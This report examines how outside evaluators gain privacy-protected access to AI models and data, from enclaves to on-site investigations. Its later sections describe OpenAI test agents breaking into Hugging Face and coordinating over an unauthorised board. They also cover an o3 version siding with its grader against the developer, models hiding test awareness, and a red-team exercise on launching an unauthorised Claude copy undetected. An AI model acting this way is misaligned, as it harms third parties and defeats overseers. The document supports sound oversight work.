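In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry labs could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The main safeguards were the application form and a licence that banned commercial use. Approved applicants received the weight files and could do any white-box research they liked on their own computers.

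About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't recall the ones people already had.

The scheme worked only if every recipient kept the files safe. If 1,000 people receive a model and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, through dishonesty or carelessness, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The leak may have done Meta little harm, since it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July. A leak could do more harm to a developer that wants to keep its model closed.

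### Recommendation logs at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups formed after a terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. Its members wanted to know whether recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see next, push people towards extremist content. In *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the non-profit of that name describes installing its PySyft software at the video platform Dailymotion and at LinkedIn. Four outside researchers used the software in this first phase, which ended in November 2023.

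The researchers could query logs of what the recommender systems had done, but not the systems' weights or activations. At Dailymotion, the data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it before running it on the real logs. The researchers received results protected by differential privacy, under a privacy budget that Dailymotion set and PySyft enforced. Differential privacy suited these logs because they contained records about individual people.

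Only statistics came back. The first researcher collected basic figures from both platforms for the others to build on. A later study asked whether Dailymotion's algorithms gave an extra push to highly suggestive videos and found that they didn't. (That is some distance from the question about extremism that had started the project.)

Nobody reported a leak, but the software wasn't yet ready for private data without OpenMined's help. The companies could refuse any question, and the researchers had no technical proof that the logs were complete. Beers and Toner hope future versions will stop owners from gaming an audit by deleting records or swapping in a different model. They also want laws to back important research that a company would prefer to refuse.

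OpenMined's project showed that companies can safely share statistics about their users. OpenMined concluded that privacy, security and intellectual property were no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight of AI systems, but that goes much too far for language models, because letting outside researchers run experiments on a model's internals is a harder problem.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

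The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute added an enclave. At first, Anthropic kept its stand-in model, GPT-2, on its own server, and the institute kept its five rows of biology questions on its own server. The model and the questions went to an H100 enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud only after both sides had approved the code. Only the researcher who started the run received the result, but all parties could read a shared log of what had happened.

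The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Trask and colleagues report that only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this went on transferring the files, running the computation and delivering the result. People therefore spent about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. (Beers and Toner give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the evaluation.)

The participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail. Some wanted an equivalent of the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making users read the certificates.

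Accounts of the trial differ on how much work remained. Beers and Toner wrote that scaling it up to the largest models would take significant engineering but that the foundational research problems had been solved. Trask and colleagues warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model, and that this needed research. Other teams have since published attacks on enclaves, which suggests that this caution was right.

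### Searching a training set nobody may read

OpenMined also worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on a search of a language model's training data. EleutherAI privately hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but some came from a non-public collection that the UK institute had supplied. That collection had a lot of material on three biological agents that stood in for more dangerous pathogens: a harmless soil bacterium, the influenza virus and a common respiratory virus (RSV).

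The evaluator wrote the search code using mock data, and EleutherAI reviewed the code before running it. The search used TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks a document higher if a search term appears often in it but rarely in other documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected the roughly 60 documents that the search flagged and released only a summary.

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
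|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (the bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search for RSV missed 40% of the relevant documents, and about eight in nine of the documents it returned were irrelevant. EleutherAI could calculate these error rates only because it already knew which documents were about the three agents. With a real company's training data, the evaluator might learn that the search had returned 0.03% of the documents without knowing how many relevant ones it had missed.

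EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works on their own data before they run it remotely. It also suggested that developers could release a few sample documents so that evaluators can see what went wrong. As at Dailymotion, the evaluator had no strong proof that the code had run on the promised data, which EleutherAI named as a concern for future work.

### A closed model and secret questions

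The most serious test so far, in the summer of 2026, used a closed model and secret questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched that January, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model. Google DeepMind announced the project in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). "Double-blind" means that the evaluators never see the weights and Google never sees the questions.

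The aim is to keep the questions out of Google's training data, which contracts can require but can't reliably ensure.

AVERI used prompts from a reserved part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

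The pilot used a real but small model. Google described it as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family when it became generally available in July 2025, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It fitted on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the pilot did not have to spread it across many machines.

Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud. PySyft handled code submission and approval, as in 2024. AVERI sent encrypted prompts and received encrypted replies, and Google could read neither, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

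AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method could work but nothing about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

#### Summaries in the design, full replies in practice

In Trask and colleagues' general framework, the enclave sends "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator. In the pilot, however, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them, so the individual outputs must have left the enclave.

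This was probably the right choice, because deciding whether a reply about self-harm is dangerous takes judgement, and Google already sends replies to paying customers. But it meant the pilot didn't test an aggregate-only rule. The pilot also isn't a precedent for sending out activations, which customers don't receive and which may reveal much more about the weights.

#### Three gaps, all on Google's side

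The first gap was Google's proprietary code, which outsiders could neither inspect nor check against the allow-list. Some of it remained because rebuilding Gemini from open-source parts was too much work for the project. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead. An attestation report can prove that such code didn't change between approval and use, but it can't show what the code does. The hashes would still have matched if the code had copied the prompts somewhere Google could read them.

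The operating system inside the enclave had a similar problem. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can compile an identical copy. An evaluator has to trust that the published hash belongs to the published source.

Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report, so a dishonest cloud provider in that position could in principle vouch for an enclave that wasn't running the agreed software.

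Each of these gaps meant the evaluators had to trust Google, the company that the enclave was supposed to keep out. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That fairly describes how the system normally works, but the system couldn't guarantee it if Google were determined to cheat.

How much this matters depends on which risk concerns the evaluator. The setup should protect well against accidental training on the prompts, because they never pass through the ordinary logs that might be used for training. To cheat deliberately, Google would have to plant or misuse code in a project that its critics were watching closely, and it would gain only a better score on a small, year-old model. A government agency with secret questions about biological weapons might reasonably want stronger protection.

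The pilot was a much weaker test of how well the weights were protected, because they stayed on Google's own cloud and the evaluators received only text, as any customer would. Some researchers want activations or gradients, which could leak information about the weights, and nothing in the pilot was designed to limit such leaks.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, not from the pilot. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, which makes its frankness about the gaps more commendable. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other developers.

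Hiding the model's architecture from the evaluator is still future work, and it would matter a great deal to anyone offering access to internals.

### Few safeguards have been combined

| Project | What outsiders studied | Owner reviewed the code | Enclave | Only summaries came back | Privacy noise and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | No | No | No | No |
| Christchurch Call, 2023 | Recommendation logs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
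| GPT-2 trial, 2024 | An open model | Yes | Yes | Not stated | None reported |
| EleutherAI's search | Training data | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
| Gemini, 2026 | A closed model's replies | Partly | Yes | No | None reported |

Only the project that was protecting information about people added privacy noise. None of the published accounts mentions a cap on outgoing bytes or a probe trained in place. These are two of the more promising ways to protect weights from a researcher, but a developer that wanted to use them would have no public example to copy.

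### Has anyone outside seen a closed model's activations?

No public pilot appears to have let independent outsiders work with the activations of a closed frontier model. The clearest evidence comes from Brundage and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received access to model internals. They listed what the deepest pilots they knew of had offered:

- testing through an API, including versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests
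- the model's written reasoning
- a limited set of non-public documents
- one interview with a member of staff
- private assurances from the company about specific claims

Access has improved since then, but mostly to text. In a pilot that started in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. It was a big step for four competitors to open unreleased models to the same outsider, but the published summary doesn't mention activations or gradients.

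Apollo Research has come closer to accessing a model's internals. Its experiment with OpenAI's o3, described earlier, involved editing the model's reasoning. In July 2026, Apollo published results from fine-tuning several intermediate versions of o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. According to MINT Research, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with whatever graded its work, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a researcher can do it without seeing the weights or activations.

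In May 2026, Apollo Research was still asking developers to give evaluators activations by default whenever they suspect that a model is hiding its awareness of a test. Apollo has worked with all the leading labs on pre-release testing, so it would probably know if outsiders were routinely getting this kind of access.

The system cards that developers publish alongside new models provide similar evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The card labels the evaluations that third parties carried out. Apollo Research cites white-box experiments on later Claude models, but Anthropic ran these itself.

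Government institutes also get unusual access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute each looked for ways past several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block attempts to misuse its models, before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes this work.

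The two projects that nearly qualify, both covered earlier, are the joint project with Anthropic staff on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Pour Demain's enclave test, which used an open model.

Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for work such as probing activations and steering, but that this tends to happen only for people with close relationships with the developer, such as its own employees. Most researchers would therefore have to join the company to study a closed model's internals.

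Some outside work may have gone unreported. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, and Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them. This secrecy also makes it hard to say which safeguards developers have used. Evaluators have learned that companies often won't promise not to train on the evaluators' test questions.

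Brundage and colleagues describe cases of ordinary API access in which developers updated a model halfway through an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling anyone. In an interpretability experiment, a probe trained before such a change might fail afterward. Recording a hash of the weights in each log entry would reveal the change.

### Working inside the developer's offices

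A developer can also bring researchers to its data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access in unusual detail.

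The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for the data they wanted.

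OpenAI put tighter limits on what the investigators could publish. It could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important to its conclusions without the report making this clear.

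Unlike an aggregate-only rule, this arrangement let the investigators look at individual cases and follow up whatever seemed strange, but they could take little away. A developer could similarly let a few vetted researchers examine activations on its own machines and leave with only the results the developer has reviewed. This would allow the exploratory work that summary statistics rule out. But a researcher might still memorise or photograph something small, and few developers could host hundreds of visitors.

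The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI to choose the data. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 largely complete records of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set.

To check whether anything was still missing from their data, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other researchers could likewise check a developer's data against a second source that overlaps with it.

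The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and they used roughly $400,000 of free credits. METR didn't notice the model lying, but couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill for future access has a reason to be lenient, whatever technology protects the model.

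A red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, spent three weeks at Anthropic as part of METR's work on the risks of AI inside the leading labs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the red-teamer had to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch an unauthorised copy without getting caught.

### What the law expects

For now, access depends mainly on whether the developer agrees to it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in September 2026 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, although similar US organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

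The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models goes further than most rules. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to MINT Research, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

The Code is clearer about what counts as adequate access for a company's own evaluators. According to Apollo Research, their access under the Code includes the model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits. Apollo wants regulators to spell out what outside evaluators should get, and proposes access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

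Under that rule, a developer that had probed its own model for unspoken awareness of being tested would have to let outsiders do something equivalent. It might be enough for the developer to fit the outsiders' probe on its own servers and return the accuracy, without handing over the activations, provided that the outsiders could choose the prompts and check which model had run.

From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. The audits will check whether companies comply with the law, so auditors may need documents and interviews more than activations. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI has complained that rules of this kind require security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.
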